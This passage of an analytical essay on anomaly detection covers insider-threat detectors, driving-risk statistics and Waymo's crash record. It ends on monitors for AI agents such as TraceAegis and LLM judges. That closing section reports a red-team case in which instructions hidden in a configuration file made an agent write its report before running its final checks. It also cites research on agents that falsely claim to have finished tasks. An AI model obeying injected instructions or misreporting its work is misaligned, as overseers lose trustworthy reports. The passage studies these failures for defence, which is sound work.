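where $a$ is the access and $c$ is the employee's context. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payroll table accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all accesses in the company. Among payroll clerks it accounts for 1 in 100, a lift of 100. Among hardware engineers it accounts for 1 in a million, a lift of 0.01. The table is rarely used in either case, but only an engineer's access to it looks odd.

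Before combining the scores, the system discards odd events that several people with similar colleagues produced at about the same time, because these usually have a shared business reason. This is safe only if attackers rarely act in groups. For each remaining person, the system sorts a week of activity into clusters of similar actions and adds up the highest score from each cluster. Opening the same strange folder 500 times therefore counts roughly once, while a strange document, a strange database table and a strange internal website count separately. An analyst then reviews the people with the highest totals and looks for an explanation.

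The analyst can't assume that a high score means misconduct. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) gives three reasons a score can be high: the day was unusual for that worker, the worker differs from the people in the training data, or the log contains fields that are hard to predict. The score alone doesn't show which reason applies.

### Axelsson's calculation

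Axelsson asked how accurate a detector would have to be before a security officer could rely on its alarms. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records on average, a figure he estimated from an earlier study of system logs. Intrusions therefore account for 20 of the day's records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

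Let $I$ mean that a record belongs to an intrusion and $A$ that it sets off an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the detector's precision:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}.$$

Suppose the detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the others. Then

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00002 \times 1}{0.00002 \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.67.$$

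The officer gets 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so about a third are false even though the detector misses nothing. If the detector catches only 70 percent of the intrusive records, the officer gets 14 true alarms and still about 10 false ones, and precision falls to about 58 percent.

Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that each intrusion affects one event and the base rate stays the same. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a precision of 2 percent. One person might have time to check 100 alarms, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking them seriously. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would distrust a device even if only half its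 alarms were false.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted that their results would hold outside the tests.

Axelsson's figures depend on the assumed rate of intrusions, and his assumption of two a day favors the detector. If the same site had one intrusion a month, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 event in 100,000 would produce about 30 false alarms for each true one. But his assumption that each intrusion affects only ten records may be too pessimistic. He acknowledged that someone using a stolen account could leave traces in many more records, which would give an anomaly detector more chances to detect the intrusion. He concluded that nobody had shown whether intrusion detection could meet the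 standard.

### Unusual activity and malicious activity

A low false positive rate is especially hard to achieve when the detector looks for the wrong thing. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. They pointed out that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, whereas an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious.

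Treating unfamiliar activity as a sign of an attack would work in a closed world, where the training data covered everything harmless that could happen. But real networks keep changing. A detector correctly flags activity as new when a team installs new software, a department moves to another building, or a faulty printer sends thousands of requests, even though none of these events is an attack.

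An anomaly detector reports a statistical deviation, but the analyst needs to know what it means for the organisation. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap. If a computer contacts 400 others in a minute, the cause could be an intruder looking for weak machines or an administrator taking an inventory. The answer depends partly on what the organisation permits, which traffic statistics don't show. Errors also do more harm here than in a system that recommends books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

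They also criticised the evidence for anomaly detectors. Organisations seldom release network traffic because it contains private information, and the best-known public test data came from a simulation that was already a decade old. They thought machine learning could still be useful for security, and advised researchers to define a narrow threat, test on real traffic where possible, and find out why a detector raised each alarm. They included correct alarms in this advice because a detector can catch an attack by picking up on an irrelevant quirk in the data.

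### Testing on invented employees

Researchers on insider threats have the same shortage of data, and most use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer explain how they generated logs of this kind for a DARPA programme. Their software simulated a large organisation for 500 days. It gave each employee friends, a place in the hierarchy, interests, personality traits and a level of job satisfaction that could change. These influenced the employee's logins, emails, web visits and use of files.

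The team then added a few misdeeds that it had scripted with counter-intelligence experts. In one script, layoffs shrink an employee's group, and the employee becomes unhappy, grows less punctual, and finally uploads company documents to Dropbox. The widely used release r4.2 covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Of these activities, 7,316 are abnormal, or about 1 in 4,500, and 70 employees account for all of them.

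*Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical recent result. The system hides one activity in a short sequence and estimates how likely that activity was, given the activities around it. If the estimate is too low, the system raises an alert. Yumlembam and colleagues tested it on parts of two larger CERT releases. The precision in the last column is calculated from their rates and test counts.

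| CERT release | Insider sequences | Normal sequences | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5.2 | 33 | 17,429 | 100 percent | 5 percent | about 3.6 percent |
| r6.2 | 131 | 74,145 | 80 percent | 15 percent | about 0.9 percent |

On r5.2 the system detected all 33 insider sequences, but about 870 of its roughly 900 alerts were false. Insider sequences were fairly common in this test, at about 1 in 530. If they were as rare as abnormal activities are in the whole r5.2 release, about 1 in 7,750, precision would fall to roughly 0.3 percent. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because those 33 sequences came from a sample of only ten users.

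This system also needed a kind of incident record. Its training data for r5.2 included 84 sequences labelled as malicious, which Yumlembam and colleagues copied many times to balance the normal sequences. Its inputs included whether a user had visited Dropbox or WikiLeaks and how often words such as "key-logging" appeared. These are sensible warning signs, but the disgruntled employee in the CERT script also uploads the files to Dropbox. The detector would have less evidence against a real insider who used another service.

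### Why scores on synthetic insiders may not carry over

A synthetic dataset contains only the links between behaviour and guilt that its makers put there. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings ad hoc. They explain that such data can confirm that a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not that those users are more likely to be malicious, because the makers decided whether they would be.

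The harmless behaviour in the CERT data is probably too tidy as well. Glasser and Lindauer deliberately added some inconsistencies, but the real logs that the DARPA programme later used were much messier, and in different ways. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the ordinary activity is so predictable that researchers may underestimate how many false alarms a large company would get. They had an interest in saying so, since they were explaining why they tested their own system on Google's data, but Glasser and Lindauer describe the same weakness.

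CERT's simulated office is also out of date. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, notes that CERT has no Slack conversations, project tickets or descriptions of code changes. CERT also lacks attackers who manipulate colleagues or gather data in several stages. Even so, it remains the main point of comparison for new detectors, and some researchers overlook that it is simulated. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes CERT r4.2 as a real company's dataset and uses it as evidence that a method works outside simulation.

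Standard tests also provide little evidence of how well detectors work on new organisations or employees. Researchers commonly train and tune a detector on the first year of CERT data and test it on the last six months, as *RMSL* (2025) does. The detector therefore starts the test with a year of the organisation's history. A security team has much less history to work with when it installs a detector at a new company or monitors an employee in their first week.

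A good overall score can also hide what the detector has picked up. Angdembay trained a language model on text versions of the daily logs of harmless CERT employees and measured how badly it predicted each new day. The text included the day's activities and facts about the employee, such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality. He reported results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

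The usual AUROC compares an insider's bad days with the normal days of everyone in the company. Here, 99.53 percent of those comparisons were between different people, so a detector could raise its AUROC by giving high scores to unusual people, whatever they did that day. Angdembay therefore also compared each insider's bad days with the same person's normal days. This AUROC was 0.684 when the score covered the whole text and 0.851 when it covered only the activities. Personal details still affected the second score, because the model read them before predicting the activities. When Angdembay attached another employee's details to the same activities, the model predicted those activities less well. TSA's officers faced complaints about profiling by appearance, and a detector that reads logs can similarly judge people by who they are, even if nobody intends it.

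Researchers can make tests more realistic by inserting fictional misconduct into records of real users' activity, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. The detector's false positive rate is then more believable because the harmless behaviour is real. Its detection rate still depends on how closely the fictional misconduct resembles what a real insider would do.

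### Ranking cases for a few checks a day

Defenders of anomaly detection have a practical reply to Axelsson. If a security team's analysts can check ten people a day, it can rank everyone by suspicion and check the top ten, instead of investigating everything above a fixed threshold. This limits the number of false alarms, and the useful measure becomes how many real insiders are among the people checked. *ADSAGE* (2020) calls this recall at budget $k$ and defines it as the share of each day's malicious users who are among the $k$ most suspicious, averaged over the days with any malicious activity.

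Recall depends heavily on how many people analysts can check each day. On CERT data, the best model in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* reached 90 percent recall with 250 checks a day and 100 percent with 425. Checking 250 people a day lets analysts ignore 93.5 percent of the data, but at ten minutes each, the checks still take more than 40 hours of work every day.

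Combining warning signs can improve the ranking. Suppose 1 employee in 10,000 is stealing data, and three warning signs are each ten times as common among thieves as among other employees. One sign raises the chance that an employee is a thief to about 1 in 1,000. If the signs are independent, all three multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the chance to about 1 in 11, which an analyst with a few free hours could reasonably investigate. But the signs often have a common innocent cause. An employee with a deadline may log in at night, open unfamiliar files and copy them to a USB drive. Treating these as independent signs would greatly overstate the chance that the employee is a thief.

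*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* tested a version of this idea on CERT r4.2. SIEM is the software security teams use to collect and compare logs. Simple rules and thresholds produced 79.72 false positives a day. Combining evidence from behaviour, email and the order of events cut this to 6.32. Another method in the comparison produced only 0.42 a day because it caught almost nobody, so a low false-positive count alone doesn't show that a method works.

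Waiting before responding to an alarm can also provide more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting makes most sense when harm builds up slowly, and less when an insider could copy a single valuable file in seconds.

Google ran the most realistic test of ranking. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device or undisclosed security flaws. They chose their own methods, and their activity was mixed with that of more than 100,000 other employees. Analysts who used Facade's ranking to make ten checks a day would have found only three or four of the fifteen. That is still far better than chance, since the same number of random checks, about 140 over the two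 weeks, would find about 0.02 of the volunteers on average.

Much of Facade's success came from combining events. Google's filtered logs contain about 10 billion events a year, so analysts checking single events would have had to read thousands a day to find most of the simulated attacks. Simpler ways of ranking people, such as adding up all of a person's scores or taking the highest, required orders of magnitude more review to match Facade's results.

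The test favoured Facade in some respects. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed analysts would recognise every attacker they checked. The researchers had also told the volunteers to look outside their usual area, which is the kind of behaviour Facade measures. Facade cannot assess AI agents in its present form, because it describes each user through human colleagues. It also cannot detect employees who misuse files they open every day for work, and Google relies on other defences for that.

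## New drivers and driverless cars before their first crash

Crashes are common enough that researchers who record how people drive can later check whether the drivers who looked risky were the ones who crashed. By contrast, TSA had no attackers to check its officers' judgements against, and Google had to ask employees to play thieves.

A new driver has no crash record, and a first year without a crash is weak evidence that they drive safely. Human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 crashes per million miles, counting only those a person would typically report to the police, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At 10,000 miles a year, that is one crash in about 25 years. An average driver has a 96 percent chance of getting through the first year without such a crash, and a driver twice as likely to crash has a 92 percent chance.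 An insurer that waits for claims would take many years to tell the two apart.

### Scoring a driver from the trip

Some insurers therefore record how people drive, a practice called telematics. Zendrive's software, for example, uses the GPS, gyroscope and accelerometer in a driver's phone to detect trips and safety-related events, according to Milliman, a consultancy that has worked with the company.

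An insurer can turn such a recording into a few numbers. Distance measures how long the driver is exposed to the risk of a crash. Speed matters because it leaves less time to react and makes a collision worse. A hard brake is a deceleration above a set threshold, and frequent hard braking suggests that the driver follows too closely or notices hazards late. Time of day counts because crash rates are higher late at night. A typical model combines these as

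$$\text{expected crashes} = m \, r \, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3},$$

where $m$ is the distance driven, $r$ is the average crash rate per mile, and the $x$ terms measure how far the driver departs from the average in speeding, hard braking and night driving. The insurer estimates the weights $\beta$ from earlier drivers whose crashes it knows about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer's braking multiplies the crash rate by 1.6 and their night driving multiplies it by 1.25. Their expected rate is then twice the average, although they have never made a claim. The method still depends on an incident record, but the record belongs to other people.

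An analyst can measure how much the driving data adds by fitting one model to facts such as age, car and address, fitting another to the same facts plus the driving data, and comparing their predictions for drivers not used to fit either model. Predicting crashes per mile, as Zendrive's score does, helps because a model that predicts total crashes could do well just by using the fact that people who drive more crash more.

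The weights may not carry over to a different kind of driver. In 2019 a Milliman consultant used Zendrive's model and his own Tesla to study whether a car drives better than a person. A person who brakes hard was often looking elsewhere, but a computer may brake hard for other reasons, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. The same score could therefore correspond to a different crash rate for a computer than for a person.

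### When a near miss can stand in for a crash

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known evidence on near misses. Researchers recorded 100 drivers for a year of ordinary driving, capturing both crashes and near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. Younger drivers had more near-crashes than older ones. Researchers later followed 42 teenagers for their first 18 months with a licence and found that they had significantly more near-crashes than their parents.

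These differences are useful to an insurer only if near-crashes predict crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues examined this with the 100-Car data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (2010). A near miss can substitute for a harm if it has the same causes and if drivers who have more near misses also have more of the harm. A count of jaywalkers, for instance, would fail the second condition if a pedestrian bridge made jaywalking rarer without making anyone drive better.

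The 100-Car data partly met both conditions. The analysis covered 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash. That ratio did not differ significantly by sex, age group, weather or lighting, but with only 68 crashes the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. The ratio did vary with traffic density and road alignment, so two equally dangerous drivers could have different numbers of near-crashes because they use different roads.

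The causes of crashes and near-crashes overlapped less well. Drivers braked, swerved or otherwise reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but in only 66 percent of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. The gap is partly due to definition, since an event usually becomes a near-crash because someone reacts in time. But it also means that a count of hard braking can miss one of the most dangerous habits, because a driver who is reading a message and never looks up may not brake before the collision.

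Guo and colleagues found that combining crashes with near-crashes gives more precise estimates but consistently understates how much a risk factor matters. Suppose distracted drivers have 10 crashes and 60 near-crashes, while attentive drivers have 2 crashes and 30 near-crashes over the same distance. Distracted drivers then have five times as many crashes, but only about 2.2 times as many crashes and near-crashes combined. The combined estimate is more precise because it uses 102 events instead of 12, but it understates how much distraction raises the risk of a crash.

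| Events counted | Distracted | Attentive | Ratio | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.1 to 23 |
| Crashes and near-crashes | 70 | 32 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.3 |

Crashes alone are hardly enough to rule out that distraction makes no difference. Combining crashes and near-crashes shows clearly that distraction is dangerous, but the resulting ratio is less than half the ratio for crashes alone. Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes are worth using when a study has too few crashes, because the direction of the bias is known. The combined count is good enough for ranking risk factors, but an insurer setting a price would need to correct for the bias.

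Later work narrowed the claim. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value statistics, a branch of mathematics for extrapolating to rare events, to the same 100-Car data. It found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the driver almost hit the vehicle in front, the same group in which reactions differed so sharply. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* graded near-crashes by severity and supported using those of high and moderate severity. Lowering the threshold for a hard brake therefore gives an insurer more events to count, but the additional events may be of little use for predicting crashes. Anyone counting near misses among AI agents would have to establish both conditions again.

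### RAND's 275 million miles

A driverless car can produce near misses too, but the public mainly wants to know whether it will kill people. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper from RAND, an American research institute, examines how far a fleet would have to drive to answer that question. Human drivers in the United States caused 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

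The $3/n$ bound for a clean record gives the answer. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate $p$, a fleet must drive $n$ miles without a death, where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover roughly 274 million miles. In 2016 the largest test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

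Even a fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have a 45 percent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Proving an improvement takes even more driving. RAND estimated that showing a 20 percent lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance and the safer fleet about 44. The fleet's total would typically vary by six or seven deaths through chance alone, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two car-industry studies for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which follows directly from the equation above.

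Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Americans suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, about 70 times the death rate, so the same equation requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### What Waymo's record can settle

The largest published record belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of RAND's distance. Waymo says this is too few miles to test deaths separately. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance and would have a 5.2 percent chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95 percent standard.

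Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent |
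| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent |

These gaps are far too large to be luck. With three serious crashes observed, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the expected number is about nine, still far below 58. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes than the people driving around them. Whether they also kill fewer people has to be inferred from injuries, and that inference depends on the same two conditions as one from near-crashes to crashes.

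In this comparison, Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison with human drivers mostly demonstrates automatic emergency braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. That seems too strong, since emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, and Waymo's largest gains are at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Waymo also cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent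 fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. However, Waymo took part in that study, and neither comparison shows how its cars would fare against a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Independent researchers have reached a similar result on a smaller record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Its researchers then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22 percent of the 736 qualified, including 64 crashes in which a Waymo car was driving without a human.

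Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to overlook about two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for the difference to disappear. The figures for single cities are less reliable. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

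### Risky driving without a crash

A car can have a dangerous habit and still have a low crash rate if the situation that triggers the habit is rare. The Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, found that most of the incidents occurred after the company said it had finished the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

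Observers could recognise this danger without crash statistics because the law sets out what a driver must do at a stopped school bus, and they could compare a single pass with that rule. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate safety dashboards can make such unusual cases seem less important, according to Infobae.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles there, so their long record on city streets couldn't show how safe they were on freeways. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the company's cars were involved in 11 incidents around closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, but Waymo stopped all freeway trips until it could fix the problem. California's motor vehicle department had called the freeway operations an imminent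 hazard.

### Why driving can be checked

Waymo could compile its record because its cars do much the same work and their miles can be added together. It pools miles from many software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each version, and it evaluates new releases separately before deployment. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own results, but the method lets it test a new version in situations known to be fatal without waiting for more deaths.

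Minor harms provided most of the statistical evidence. Waymo's cars had about 60 injury crashes for each crash that caused a serious injury or death, so researchers could detect a difference in injuries long before a difference in deaths. Companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, and an injured person or a deployed airbag is hard to overlook. By contrast, around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

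Even reliable crash counts can't be converted into crash rates without the distance driven, which the law doesn't require companies to disclose. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other driverless car companies, but neither had published its mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates.

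## Learned baselines for AI agents

A company that already looks for unusual activity among its employees can do the same for its AI agents. This requires a baseline, which software can learn from the traces of normal sessions. An engineer can record which tools an agent called, in what order, how often and with what inputs, and how much time and computing power it used, all without reading the agent's reasoning.

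Suppose an agent handles refunds. In normal sessions it makes four to eight tool calls, looks up the order before issuing a refund, and never refunds more than the customer paid. A session with 60 calls has an unusual count, a refund issued before the lookup has an unusual order, and a refund of ten times the price has an unusual input. A detector that tracks only count, only order, or only input would miss the other two anomalies.

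### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that works from tool-call records alone. A gateway, a program that all of the agent's tool calls pass through, records each call's input, output and place in the sequence. An operator can therefore use the detector on an agent whose prompts and reasoning are secret.

Their main example is an agent that directs patients to clinics. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks another tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then collects a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. A detector that memorised whole sequences would need to see every possible order of departments before it stopped raising false alarms. TraceAegis avoids this as follows:

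1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal session, and adjusts the levels until they fit all the sessions. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and all the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
2. It splits each session into short sequences with one tool from each level. The ankle patient's session becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
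3. A language model writes a rule for each short sequence from its inputs and outputs, and merges similar rules. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain did in another, the merged rule allows both.
4. TraceAegis splits each new session in the same way. It flags the session if any short sequence is new. If all are familiar, a language model checks whether the inputs and outputs fit the rules. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic passes the check on order but fails this one.

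To test the method, Liu, Ruan and colleagues built the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions from each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions contained a new sequence of calls, caused by an improper request or by malicious instructions in a tool's response. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

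The published results include precision, recall and accuracy but no false positive rate. Those three figures imply that each test used 300 normal sessions, which gives the counts below.

| Language model inside TraceAegis | Clinic: caught of 300 | Clinic: false alarms of 300 | Purchasing: caught of 300 | Purchasing: false alarms of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |
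| GPT-OSS-120B | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 282 | 47 | 259 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 280 | 108 | 214 | 65 |

The false positive rate ranges from 1 to 36 percent, depending on the model and the agent. Even DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 percent in the clinic would be too high for a screen used on its own. If 1 session in 1,000 were abnormal, 100,000 sessions would produce about 96 true alarms and 3,330 false ones, so precision would be below 3 percent.

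The learned workflow helped. Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 233 of the 300 abnormal clinic sessions and raised 15 false alarms. The levels matter most, because when the researchers removed them and the rules had to cover whole sessions, DeepSeek-V3's false alarms rose from 10 to about 146.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's internal red team hid instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before running the final checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such cases. The researchers gave no count of false alarms for this test.

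All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, which is the easiest kind to learn. An agent that can write and run any program doesn't have a small set of tools with a stable order. In TraceAegis, new sessions can also add relations between tools but can't remove them. If the history that the operator believes to be normal includes an attack, TraceAegis will accept that attack's sequence of calls until someone rebuilds the baseline.

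### Other ways to learn what is normal

TraceAegis describes a workflow in human-readable rules. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces each trace to 16 features, such as the number of steps, the number of different tools and the time taken. It studies two multi-agent systems, one that analyses the stock market and one that researches and writes.

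One method, support vector data description (SVDD), draws a boundary around normal traces and flags any trace outside it. Another, XGBoost, learns from both normal traces and traces that people have labelled as anomalous. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System and method | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market, SVDD | 422 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
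| Stock market, XGBoost | 425 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
| Research and writing, SVDD | 84 of 86 | 12 of 49 |
| Research and writing, XGBoost | 85 of 86 | 6 of 49 |

The two methods caught almost the same anomalies, but SVDD raised more false alarms. This suggests that the main drawback of having no labelled failures is the extra time reviewers spend checking false alarms.

These scores partly reflect how the researchers defined an anomaly. They labelled a trace anomalous if it contained an error, left the path that experts expected, or used any agent or tool more than once, though many agents have good reasons to use a tool twice. Counts of steps and tools were among the most influential features, and a detector that counts steps will find repeated calls. Both methods did worst on short traces in which the agent took a wrong turn without looping or causing an error.

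An operator with no failures to learn from can also create them. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with correct traces from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. They inserted a mistake at a chosen step, then had a language model write the rest of the session as if the mistake had happened. This gave them 31,742 altered traces, each paired with its original, and they knew where every error began without searching for it.

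A small language model trained on these pairs had a precision of 82.9 percent and a recall of 82.5 percent on traces it had not seen, and it identified the exact step and nature of the error in 53.8 percent of cases. Without this training, the same model had a recall of 69.0 percent and identified the exact step and nature of the error in only 5.5 percent of cases. A model twice the size, also without this training, did about as badly.

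The training carried over fairly well to unfamiliar work. A version trained without tasks involving physical environments detected errors in such tasks almost as well as one trained with them, although it was worse at finding the exact step. But the same procedure produced the altered traces in every test, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the writing of the model that continued them, a cue that would be absent from an agent's own mistakes.

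In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) learned a baseline from successful sessions alone, so they didn't need artificial failures. They used the benchmark τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. A session succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer.

Their detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside the language model as it processes text, just before each action. From the successful sessions it learns the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. It then scores step $t$ of a new session as

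$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations and $d$ is its length, which is 4,096 for the main model they tested. A typical step from a successful session scores about 1. The session's score is that of its most unusual step.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 sessions, 64 of which had succeeded. Because failing sessions tend to be longer, Naagarajan and Streif also tested rules that ignore what happens in the session. Transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.640, and the number of steps gave 0.716. When they removed the effect of length from the detector's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.679, so the 0.787 alone overstates how informative the activations are.

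Precision is low here too. When combined with two other signals and set to flag 10 percent of successful sessions, the detector caught 63 percent of failures. At that setting, 25 percent of its alerts are correct if 5 percent of sessions fail, but only 6 percent are correct if 1 percent fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to choose which sessions people should review first. The detector needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

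### The 0.65 ceiling for language-model judges

Many operators skip the baseline and use a language model to judge whether a session went well. Naagarajan and Streif tried this with one model, which labeled 99 percent of the sessions as failures. When they ranked sessions by its predicted probability of failure, the AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing. They also cite a finding that no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

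That finding comes from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Advani tested the judges on 295 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, with the agent's closing message hidden. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full task specification.

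Naagarajan and Streif think the judges perform poorly because the transcript doesn't contain the answer, since a successful session and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message. Advani thinks the judges had enough information but were misled by confident language. His own detectors partly support this. A simple classifier that weighs words and phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the text must contain useful clues. If reviewers could check a tenth of sessions, this classifier would show them 72 percent of the false claims, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But it was trained on labelled examples of false claims, which a new operator may not have.

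The ceiling applies to judges from 2025 or earlier and to one kind of failure. It is weak evidence about whether a judge would notice a dangerous command, because the command appears in the trace, while a judge can detect a refund that never happened only by noticing that it is missing.

### Failed sessions and dangerous sessions

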